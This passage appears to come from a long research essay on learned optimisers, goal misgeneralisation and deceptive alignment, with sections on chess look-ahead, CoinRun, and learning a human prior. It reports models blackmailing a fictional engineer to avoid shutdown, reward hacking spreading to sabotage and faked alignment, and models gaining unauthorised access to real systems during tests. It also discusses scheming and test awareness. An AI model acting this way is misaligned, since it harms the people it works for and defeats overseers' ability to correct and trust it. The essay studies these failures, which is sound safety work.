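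Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the look-ahead extended to the fifth and seventh moves but grew progressively weaker. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two lines of play that were about equally good. Disrupting a later move in one line often made the network more likely to begin the other, which is evidence that it considers both lines and compares them in some way. But Cruz can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The network also used different components for positions that end in checkmate and those that don't, which suggests a collection of specialised methods.

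### When habits override look-ahead

A network can contain a working look-ahead mechanism and still not act on it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would choose at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final layer replaced it, usually with a quieter one. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. On these puzzles, the tests that Jenner and colleagues had used showed look-ahead still operating normally.

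The later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. Safe play is sensible in most games, so the network had learned a prior that suited ordinary positions but overrode a calculated answer in unusual ones.

The training objective did not cause the network's mistakes. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, it gave the correct move 93% of the weight on average. In 97% of cases, the network also estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the one it chose. It could therefore represent a suitable score without choosing the move that scored highest. Under the 2019 definition, it is hard to call a network like this an optimiser as a whole, even if part of it searches, because the search is one of several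 influences on what it does.

### Planned rhymes

Predicting the next word well can require predicting something about later words too. A comment under *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* gives the example of answering "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" with "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", the model has to predict something about the word that follows.

This doesn't require a search. If the model expects "astronomer" with 95% probability and "stargazer" with 5%, it can add up the probabilities of the words that begin with a vowel sound and get 95% for "An". The model represents both candidates but averages over them instead of choosing the one that scores best.

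*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer-range example in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, words that rhyme with "grab it" were already active at the break between the lines, and the model wrote the second line to end in "rabbit". Suppressing the representation of "rabbit" made the model end the line with "habit" instead, and inserting one for "green" made it end the line with "green".

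The planned word therefore helps to determine the words that lead up to it. The model had both "rabbit" and "habit" as candidates, and it represented the sound that the last word had to match. But the experiment doesn't show that it drafted alternative lines and compared them. It could have planned without searching, by picking a likely rhyme by association and then writing towards it.

Other models may not plan rhymes in this way. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested three families of openly available models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. In all three families, probes could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, and more clearly in larger models. But replacing the activations there changed the choice of rhyme only in the largest Gemma model tested, which has 27 billion parameters. Probes alone would have made planning seem much more widespread.

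### Reasoning in text

Reasoning models are language models trained with reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before answering. They can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, and much of this is visible in their text. Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, which learned to correct itself in this way through training that was mainly reinforcement learning. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* describes a more literal form of search, in which a language model was trained to write out a tree of possible continuations in games such as chess and Connect Four.

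Whether this satisfies the 2019 definition depends on what counts as the system. The network produces one token per run, so comparing two approaches may take thousands of runs. If the system includes the text the network has written so far, it contains both the candidates and the comparison. In that case, a reasoning model that drafts three proofs, finds errors in two and submits the third has searched.

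The objective is less clear. It often comes from the prompt, such as a request to prove a theorem or make a program pass its tests. The model represents this objective while it works on the task, which seems to meet the definition as written. But the next prompt can replace it, whereas Christiano is concerned about an objective that training has put into the model.

The written comparison also may not determine the answer. If it does, then, as in the Sokoban and chess tests, intervening on it should have a predictable effect: deleting a rejected option, or reversing the stated reason for rejecting it, should change the answer. If the answer doesn't change as predicted, the model may have selected it outside the written comparison.

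Written reasoning could reduce the pressure on a network to search internally. The network can carry out a longer search in text than in a single forward pass, and if the written search already finds the right answer, an internal search would have few errors left to correct.

There is reason to expect some pressure in the other direction. Sandmann and colleagues describe a reasoning model as guiding a search over possible lines of reasoning, after which reinforcement learning trains it on the successful ones. Leela's network was similarly trained on the results of an external search, and it came to look ahead by itself. The parallel is loose, because Leela's network had to reproduce the result in a single run, whereas a reasoning model can keep writing out its steps. It becomes closer if developers reward short answers, since the model then has to do more work per word.

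The Sokoban agent visibly walked in circles while its plan improved internally, but the loops revealed nothing about that plan. Written words could provide computing time in the same way, because a transformer can reuse the activations it computed for earlier words. Training that penalised a model for writing down certain options, without changing which answers earned a reward, would encourage it to compare those options internally. By this reasoning, hidden search is more likely when developers restrict the text than when they leave it free. The evidence for this comes from small game-playing networks, so it is a weak guide to how strong the effect would be in a language model.

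## Does what is learned pursue a goal of its own?

The Sokoban agent appears to search for ways to connect boxes to targets, and its training rewarded it for putting boxes on targets. A network can therefore learn to search without acquiring a goal that conflicts with its developers'. Evidence for the third claim, that the learned reasoner has a goal of its own, has to come from models whose behaviour serves a goal other than the one their developers intended. Misbehaviour in a new situation is not enough, because a model can misbehave without any goal.

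### Three kinds of failure

The memorising predictor in the coin example makes bad predictions about a new kind of coin because its learned prior doesn't cover that kind. Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* gives another example, from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. An image classifier learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. When researchers swap the colours, it sorts by colour rather than shape, although either rule would have fitted the training data equally well. The classifier may have learned a rule that nobody wanted, but it isn't pursuing a goal.

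Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system acts competently in new situations but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. The maze agent that travels to red objects instead of doors would be an example. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training only because good behaviour serves a different goal, usually by protecting the model from being changed.

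Cotra compares the developers to a child who has inherited a company and must hire someone to run it. Some candidates are saints who want to help. Others are sycophants who want the child to be pleased with the results, much like the instrumental policy. The rest are schemers who want control of the company for their own purposes, and all three kinds may do equally well at the interview.

| Failure | In training | In a new situation | Likely effect of more varied training |
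|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prior with no goal | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs that serve no goal | Helps if it covers the new situation |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Reaches the intended goal | Skilfully reaches something else | Helps if it separates the two goals |
| Deceptive alignment | Does what the trainers want | Does so only while this serves its own goal | May only improve its picture of what the trainers want |

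### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it in random places after training, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

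Narrow training data explain much of this. In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour either. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere.

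The network's built-in prior also contributed, since something made "go right" easier to learn than "get the coin". A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows this more clearly. They first trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner, so going to the corner no longer always worked. These agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large, so the built-in prior outweighed some evidence about the reward rather than only breaking a tie.

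In another maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not distinguish between colour and shape as the goal, so neither choice is a mistake in itself.

A better built-in prior might have prevented some of these failures, but they don't follow the mechanism in Christiano's argument. In CoinRun, the built-in prior favours the wrong rule directly, and no reasoner with a better prior has to develop inside the network. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* reports that a different learning algorithm, ACE, did generalise to the coin. But ACE kept learning on the test levels, without rewards, so its success may come from the extra data as well as from a better bias.

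### Does the agent have a goal?

Langosco and colleagues define a goal by behaviour. They compare two explanations of an agent's path τ through a level. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward R, and the other treats it as a "device" d that follows a fixed policy:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The η terms are prior probabilities for the possible rewards and devices. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward in new situations but its path is, on average, more probable under the first explanation than under the second.

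For example, suppose the possible goals are the coin and the right-hand end, with equal prior probability. The path that runs past the coin has probability 0.1 if the goal is the end and 0.0001 if it is the coin. The goal-directed explanation then gives the path a probability of about 0.05, and the end is a thousand times as likely as the coin to be the goal. If the only devices considered press buttons at random, they are very unlikely to produce this path, so the agent counts as goal-directed. But suppose the prior gives a 10% chance to a device that always moves right and jumps over whatever is in the way. That device is certain to produce the path, so the device explanation gives the path a probability of at least 0.1. This is higher than 0.05, so the agent no longer counts as goal-directed. The classification therefore depends on the prior over explanations as well as on the behaviour.

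Evidence from inside the CoinRun network also counts against a single goal. The network had two outputs, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The actor had learned to move right, whereas the critic had learned to associate reward with a particular location. A learned optimiser under the 2019 definition would instead use one objective to score its options. CoinRun therefore shows that capable behaviour can serve the wrong end, but not that the network searches for ways to achieve it.

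### What cheating teaches a language model

A wrong goal can also come from a flawed reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks, where cheating earned a reward. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, pretend to be aligned and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent.

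The flawed reward explains why the model cheated but not why it misbehaved in other ways, because the coding tasks did not reward the other misbehaviour. One of the remedies suggests why the misbehaviour spread. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This makes sense if the model had learned from text that someone who cheats against the rules is likely to behave badly in other ways, since cheating that the prompt allows does not imply this.

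If this is right, the cause is a learned prior about people and characters, and the network's built-in prior need not be weak. A network with an excellent built-in prior would learn the same association from the same text, perhaps faster. The reasoning about harmful goals comes closer to deceptive alignment than anything in CoinRun, but the researchers deliberately gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat. The experiment shows that a bad reward can produce such behaviour, but not how often it would in a model trained without being given that knowledge.

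### Falling back on stories

In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, language models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for this behaviour in the Claude 4 models:

- The safety training rewarded it by mistake.
- Other training, such as training for capabilities, generalised badly.
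- The safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and didn't cover situations where the model acts on its own with tools, so the model fell back on expectations from pretraining.

They think the third explanation is largely responsible. On this account, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in such a story would, based partly on science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in one test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. More training on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, although these stories weren't about blackmail. In a larger experiment, training on stories and on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

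Kutasov and colleagues also compared ways of using examples of good behaviour to train Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 3% |
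| Conversations in which it advises a user who faces a dilemma | About 1% |

The advice conversations were the least like the tests, and the researchers needed only three million tokens of them. The model trained on them also did better in a broader audit than the models trained on dilemmas resembling the tests. Training on those dilemmas had mainly corrected the behaviour being tested, while training on the advice had changed something more general.

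If changing a model's expectations improves its behaviour, that doesn't prove the original expectations caused the problem, just as aspirin curing a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. Kutasov and colleagues also argue against the first two explanations on the grounds that alignment improved during reinforcement learning, even in their baseline model. But they ran this experiment on tasks chosen to teach harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about whether other tasks, such as coding, had made earlier models worse. They also say they don't expect their methods to prevent cheating when training tasks encourage it.

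If the explanation is right, the failure again comes from a learned prior, because the model has learned how fictional AIs behave. The model need not have a goal of its own either, because the tests gave it a strong goal in its instructions. In one example, it came up with its own plan to pursue that goal, reasoning that it couldn't go on serving American interests if it were shut down. Anthropic has proposed a related theory, the persona selection model, to explain why modern training tends to produce human-like AIs.

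A real AI system can cause harm while pursuing only the goal it was assigned. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. They were pursuing the goal the testers had set. Anthropic judged that they had done so recklessly but found no attempt at concealment.

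### How far does alignment training reach?

If a model has one goal that governs everything it does, training that changes the goal should change its behaviour in every context. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

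Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and compliance with requests designed to get around safety rules. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods outperformed those from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, the failures already had good public tests, and Anthropic notes that the study didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

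Poor generalisation suggests that many models have a collection of habits that depend on the situation, instead of a single goal. This is a problem for developers who want to instil a good goal, but it also counts against training having already produced a unified bad one. The evidence is ambiguous, though, because a model with a hidden goal might also generalise poorly if it changed its behaviour only where its trainers were checking.

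### Looking for deceptive alignment

Hubinger begins his case for deceptive alignment by assuming that developers will solve problems like CoinRun. They can move the coin, find other situations where the model goes wrong and train on those too. Eventually a model needs to understand what its developers want to score well. Hubinger points out that it could still do what they want for different reasons. It might share their goal, it might have a goal of following their instructions, or it might comply as a means to some other goal. These models behave identically in training, so only the biases of the training process can determine which one results.

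Hubinger considered two ways those biases might work. If training is highly path-dependent, small differences early on can lead to very different models. Which kind of model is likelier then depends on how many changes it takes to reach each kind, and how much each change improves the score. Hubinger cited an experiment in which several copies of the language model BERT received the same further training and sometimes generalised in completely different ways. If training has low path dependence, it finds roughly the simplest model that fits the data, whatever route it takes. Hubinger leaned slightly towards this view, partly because Mingard and colleagues found a close match between gradient descent and random sampling. He argued that deceptive alignment was the default outcome in both cases.

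Researchers can't distinguish these models by their behaviour in training, so they have begun to look inside them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe another copy's activations in words, and a third to reconstruct the activations from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they used this method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

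A deceptively aligned model would need to recognise tests. But an honest model might recognise them too, since its training data includes a great deal about how people test AI systems. Stronger evidence of deceptive alignment would be a model that behaves worse when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking, in ways that consistently serve one goal. Such evidence may become harder to get from written reasoning, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is, according to Lindsey, much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

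Hubinger doesn't think that most current models are deceptive. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he wrote that most current language models seemed "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones.

### How many goals fit the data?

The best-known argument for expecting deception from future models is a counting argument. As Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Scheming AIs*, a model must have a fairly specific goal to care about what its developers intended, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would help it achieve that goal later. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well, so training seems likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which there are many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there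 is a reason to rule it out. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming that developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme.

Belrose and Pope (2024) parody the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises its training data can do anything on other inputs. There are more functions that memorise than functions that generalise, so by the same reasoning networks should never generalise.

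They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. As in the experiments of Mingard and colleagues, it did far better on new inputs than a function chosen at random from those that fitted its examples. It did so even though networks can also represent functions that fit the examples but do badly on new inputs. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored less than 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training on the same data reached 98.5%, although many of the bad networks were close by in parameter space.

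Belrose and Pope argue that it is a mistake to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton also gives a low probability of deceptive alignment in AI capable of transforming society.

The parody succeeds against a count that gives every function or goal the same weight. Several replies under the essay say that nobody should count this way, because a count means nothing without a prior, which specifies how much weight each possibility gets. One reply adds that, for a sensible prior over strings of bits, counting and simplicity amount to the same thing. If only the first 100 bits of a 1,000-bit program affect what it does, the other 900 can be anything, so there are 2⁹⁰⁰ versions of the program. A program that needs 200 bits has only 2⁸⁰⁰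 versions. Simple functions therefore get more weight in the count, and it is no longer surprising that networks generalise.

The same method can be applied to goals. Suppose the prior gives a model of L bits the weight 2⁻ᴸ. Leave out the parts that every capable model needs. A deceptive model then needs s bits for the machinery of deception, plus gᵢ bits to specify its particular goal, while a model with the intended goal needs a bits to specify that goal. The total weights are

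$$W_{\text{deceptive}} = 2^{-s}\sum_i 2^{-g_i} \le 2^{-s}, \qquad W_{\text{intended}} = 2^{-a}$$

The sum over goals can't exceed 1, however many goals there are, provided that no goal's code is the beginning of another's. The variety of possible goals can therefore at most offset the bits needed to specify one. If deception takes 50 bits and the intended goal takes 40, models with the intended goal have at least a thousand times the weight of all deceptive models combined. If the intended goal takes 60 bits, the deceptive models can have up to a thousand times the weight of those with the intended goal.

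The dispute is therefore about whether the machinery of deception or the intended goal takes more bits to describe under the network's own prior, and nobody has measured either. A weak prior doesn't settle this, because it can lengthen both descriptions. In the language where every character appears ten times, both would be ten times as long if written directly, so a 10-bit difference would become a 100-bit difference in the same direction. A weak prior favours deception only if it lengthens the description of the intended goal more than that of the machinery of deception.

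### What is known about the network's prior over goals

One participant in the discussion cited CoinRun as evidence that the intended goal is often simple enough for a network to learn. Only a few training levels had a randomly placed coin, and a vast number of strange policies would have fit those levels without seeking coins in general, but the network learned to seek coins. Similarly, language models trained on instructions mostly in English also follow instructions in other languages. Anyone who argues that networks almost never learn what people intend would have to explain these successes.

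Another participant replied that CoinRun agents are far too simple to scheme. A model that understands its own training could behave well on every training example, including the levels with a moved coin, whatever its long-term goal. Moving the coin works because an agent that has learned to go right then scores badly, but a successful schemer would still score well. The success of varied data against goal misgeneralisation is therefore weak evidence about deceptive alignment. The participant accepted that deception, like the instrumental policy, takes some extra computation, but thought this might hardly matter in a model already capable of long-term planning.

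Belrose and Pope give some reasons to think networks have a prior against scheming. Deep networks behave partly like collections of shallower ones, which would be bad at long chains of reasoning. Networks are also biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that nobody is watching. They also think interest in scheming has been influenced too much by Christiano's work on agents inside the universal prior, which no real network resembles.

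The point about shallow networks is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, since these can carry out a long chain of steps over many words. The preference for smooth functions is also hard to apply, because a small change in a prompt, such as adding the word "not", often changes what a good answer is, and language models learn to respond to such changes. The preference may make scheming less likely, but it doesn't rule out sudden changes in behaviour.

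Belrose and Pope also question whether finding an objective inside a network would reveal what the network pursues. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If N is very large, the system is more likely to find a plan that fools the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever instead of operating. It won't start blackmailing lawyers to prevent lawsuits, even though it searches with an explicit objective.

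The search can select only from the plans that the language model proposes. If the model proposes a particular plan with probability q, the chance that the plan appears among N proposals is at most Nq. If q is one in a trillion, a thousand proposals give at most a one in a billion chance that the system considers the plan. The learned prior over plans can therefore matter more than the objective that selects among them.

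This protection is weaker if the system can use earlier scores to improve its proposals, as a reasoning model can when it revises a plan. Each revision makes some initially very improbable plans more likely. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect over many tasks by making high-scoring kinds of plan more common. A search that starts among harmless plans may therefore not stay there.

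## Can the pressure be removed or made harmless?

Christiano's preferred remedy is to give the learner a prior so good that no reasoner inside the model can beat it. The prior can be imperfect, since a network with limited computing power can only approximate, but the network should not be able to learn a new one that predictably does better. For instance, a learner that starts with the sensible programming language doesn't need an interpreter, although it will still make mistakes. Christiano also considered keeping the bad prior and containing the results, but thinks a system with an inferior method will always tend to adopt a better one.

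### Learning the prior from people

Nobody can write the human prior down as a formula, so in 2020 Christiano proposed learning it from human judgements, a scheme known as "learning the prior" or "imitative generalisation". Suppose D is a set of past questions x with known answers y, and D* is a set of new questions. For example, D might contain forecasting questions from the last few years, and D* questions about the next few. Normally, developers train a network on D and apply it to D*, so the network's built-in prior determines how it extrapolates from one to the other.

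If D were small, a person could study it and then answer a random sample of D*. A network trained on those answers could do the rest. It would only have to generalise between questions of the same kind, while the step from past to future would come from a person. But D may contain billions of examples, so Christiano adds a background text, Z, that records what D has to teach, such as trends, assumptions and estimates. The scheme then works as follows:

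1. People judge how likely various background texts are to be true, without looking at D. A network learns to predict their judgements, which gives P(Z).
2. People take a text as given and answer single questions from D. Another network learns to predict the probabilities they would assign, which gives P(y | x, Z).
3. A computer searches for the text Z* with the highest score on D.
4. People use Z* to answer a random sample of D*.
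5. A final network learns to imitate those answers and handles the remaining questions.

The score in step 3 is

$$\log P(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P(y \mid x, Z)$$

This is the logarithm of Bayes' rule, without the term for P(D), which is the same for every Z. It assumes that the answers to different questions are independent once Z is fixed. Each person therefore needs to consider only one example at a time, and the computer adds up the results.

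Beth Barnes, who worked on the scheme with Christiano at OpenAI, illustrates it with photographs of dogs. Every husky in D stands on snow, but some of those in D* stand on grass. A network might learn that a photograph with a white lower half shows a husky. A person would think it far more likely that "husky" means a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf, even without knowing the breed. With invented numbers, the scores in bits might be:

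| Background text | Prior probability, judged by people | Bits for the prior | Log loss on D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies are photographs with a white lower half | 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 100 | 119.9 |
| Huskies are fluffy dogs that resemble wolves | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 100 | 106.6 |

Both texts fit D equally well, so the choice between them depends on the human prior. If the first text predicted the labels in D more than 13.3 bits better than the second, the computer would choose the first despite the prior. In practice, the labellers could use a guide to dog breeds instead. Barnes says the scheme is needed only when the pattern in D is too complicated for people to find by looking at a few examples.

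### Judging a text too large to read

To compete with an ordinary network, Z has to contain everything useful that such a network would learn from D. This may not fit into readable prose. Barnes imagines a blind labeller who has only a text to work from. The text would need instructions for finding edges in an image pixel by pixel before it could describe ears or tails.

Christiano at first imagined that Z could be as large as a library, with another model producing passages on request. People could consult AI assistants, or listen to two AI systems debate what Z implies about a question. This seems manageable for step 2, since a person can answer one question by looking up a few relevant passages. Step 1 is harder because it requires the probability that everything in Z is true.

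In 2022, Geoffrey Irving, Shah and Hubinger examined whether people could estimate the probability of Z by judging small pieces of it. If Z makes a thousand independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. One certainly false claim reduces the probability to zero. Real claims also depend on each other, so multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong answer.

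Checking small groups of claims doesn't solve this. For example, Z might contain three claims about the roll of a four-sided die: that the result is "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "2 or 3". Each claim has probability 1/2, and any two are both true with probability 1/4, but all three can't be true at once. If the last claim is "1 or 4" instead, these probabilities stay the same, but all three claims are true when the die shows 1. Someone who checked the claims only in pairs couldn't tell a consistent Z from an inconsistent one, and a dishonest debater could exploit this.

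People also can't easily divide Z into unrelated topics. Irving points out that a model that generates statements may be able to move by tiny steps from a sentence about huskies to one about tomatoes. Neighbouring sentences would mean almost the same thing, so there would be no natural place to draw a boundary between the two unrelated topics.

About a year after proposing the scheme, Christiano had become less optimistic about compressing Z and thought it would have to look much like the parameters of a network. Irving also considered this likely. Barnes had already suggested a version in which Z is a network with written labels on its parts. A person could see that a part labelled "husky detector" responds only to snow, and judge the combination implausible. This would work only if people understood the network well enough to check the labels. People who could do that could also inspect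 an ordinary trained network, so the scheme would depend on progress in interpretability instead of replacing it.

### The networks inside the scheme

Shah raised a problem that would remain even with a perfect Z. The scheme rewards the final network for generalising as people do, but the network might still seek power and give human-like answers only as a means to it. Shah suggested that a technique for preventing this might also fix the problems caused by unsafe priors, and developers might then not need a human-like prior.

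Drawing the training questions at random from D* doesn't rule such a network out. One commenter imagined a network that trains on N questions, then answers 10N more from the same pool. On each question, it has a 1/(10N) chance of giving a catastrophic answer. It has about a 90% chance of getting through training without one, and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the scheme limits only the average error and that developers would need other methods against rare failures. With the scheme, developers would at least know what a good answer looks like, which they need to train against bad ones.

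The networks that imitate people start with the same built-in prior as any other network. To predict what a thoughtful person would conclude from Z, they may need a description of reasoning and planning, which, by Demski's argument, a learned optimiser could reuse. Learning the prior therefore removes the reward for finding a better way to extrapolate from D to D*, but may leave a reward for finding a better way to model people.

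### Better starting parameters

A network's starting parameters are part of its built-in prior, and researchers have tried to improve them directly. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) began with a Bayesian model that favours artificial languages with short definitions, such as "one or more copies of AB". They drew many languages from it and trained a copy of an LSTM on each. After training each copy, they adjusted the original's starting parameters so that the next copy would learn more from a few examples.

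They then tested the network on 56 new languages. A standard network needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner to do equally well, while the network with tuned parameters came close to the Bayesian learner. It was also much faster, taking at most two and a half minutes for a language, whereas the Bayesian learner took between a minute and a week. McCoy and Griffiths also trained both kinds of network on up to 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children:

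| Units per layer | Share of the text | Perplexity, standard | Perplexity, tuned | Bits saved per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1/32 | 57.4 | 51.2 | 0.165 |
| 1,024 | 1/2 | 23.4 | 22.7 | 0.044 |
| 1,024 | All | 19.75 | 19.67 | 0.006 |

Large networks with very little text gained little, but in these three cases the benefit shrinks as the amount of data grows, as we would expect from a better prior.

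It is less clear what the network had acquired. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) tuned networks on 5,000 languages, favouring simple ones in some runs and complex ones in others, and found no difference in how well the networks learned afterwards. Tuning on a single language could help as much, provided that language required a useful skill such as counting. Networks called GRUs, which can't keep an unlimited count, gained nothing. Goodale and colleagues conclude that tuning builds reusable mechanisms, though they didn't look inside the networks for counters.

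*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that tuning gives a network a favourable starting point, not a prior over hypotheses. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples of a new language. When Well and colleagues trained for longer, the network overfitted on all 56 languages. In one test, it learned from 1,000 strings, each made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, up to 16 of each. It could then predict where a string should end for up to 38 a's, but failed on every longer string. Training on 100,000 examples raised this limit only to 45. The Bayesian learner found the rule itself, which works for any length.

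A starting point that helps the network learn from little data still improves the built-in prior. But these results show that this prior may not be the one the developers meant to install, and that further training can override it.

### Training on brackets before text

Other researchers prepare a language model for text by first giving it ordinary training on artificial data, a stage they call pre-pretraining. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) used strings of brackets in which every opening bracket eventually closes, although different types may cross. A model with a billion parameters then reached the same loss with 33% fewer total tokens than without this stage. Components it had developed for the brackets continued to matter for grammar. Random strings made the later loss worse, so the benefit came from the structure of the data.

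Two studies from autumn 2026 disagree about how useful this is. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues found benefits in models with up to seven billion parameters (*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, 2026). At three billion parameters, the bracket stage saved at least 21 billion tokens of later training. The gains appeared only with artificial tasks that made the model better at retrieving information from far back in a text, and they did not consistently come with better grammar.

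Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* that pre-pretraining never beat ordinary text on validation loss when both had the same total computing budget. They reproduced an earlier 5.4% improvement in perplexity from training on simulated grids of cells. Starting the network's token representations from a much narrower random distribution then improved the baseline enough to close the gap. When they gave the artificial stage extra computing power, some benefit remained at 50 and 100 million tokens of text but disappeared by a billion.

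The studies don't directly contradict each other, because Yamaguchi and colleagues kept the starting distribution fixed and report benchmark scores, while Stern and colleagues varied it and focus on loss. Stern and colleagues also found that training on text erased what the models had learned in the artificial stage. Mixing the artificial data in throughout training preserved those skills but didn't significantly improve the loss on text. A starting bias protects against a learned optimiser only if it lasts long enough to affect what the network learns.

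None of these experiments was designed to measure whether a better start makes learned optimisation more or less likely. It could make it less likely by leaving less for a learned prior to improve. But according to Stern and colleagues, developers design the artificial data to encourage in-context learning, so a successful first stage may put a learning procedure into the network earlier. Training on random programs, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did, is the broadest version of this approach. The developers at least choose the data, and Goodale's results suggest that the network may acquire something as simple as a counter.

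### Asking for help when plausible models disagree

A learner with an imperfect prior might still be safe if it noticed when a decision depended on which hypothesis was true. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that imitates a person, the demonstrator, and asks the demonstrator to act when its leading models disagree. The learner ranks its models of the demonstrator by their current probability. A model counts as plausible if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the models above it. If M is the set of plausible models, the learner takes action a by itself with probability

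$$p_{\text{act}}(a) = \min_{m \in M} p_m(a), \qquad p_{\text{ask}} = 1 - \sum_a p_{\text{act}}(a)$$

Suppose one model gives "left" a probability of 70% and "right" 30%, and another gives them 60% and 40%. The learner goes left 60% of the time, goes right 30% of the time, and asks the remaining 10% of the time. If one model is certain of "left" and the other of "right", it always asks.

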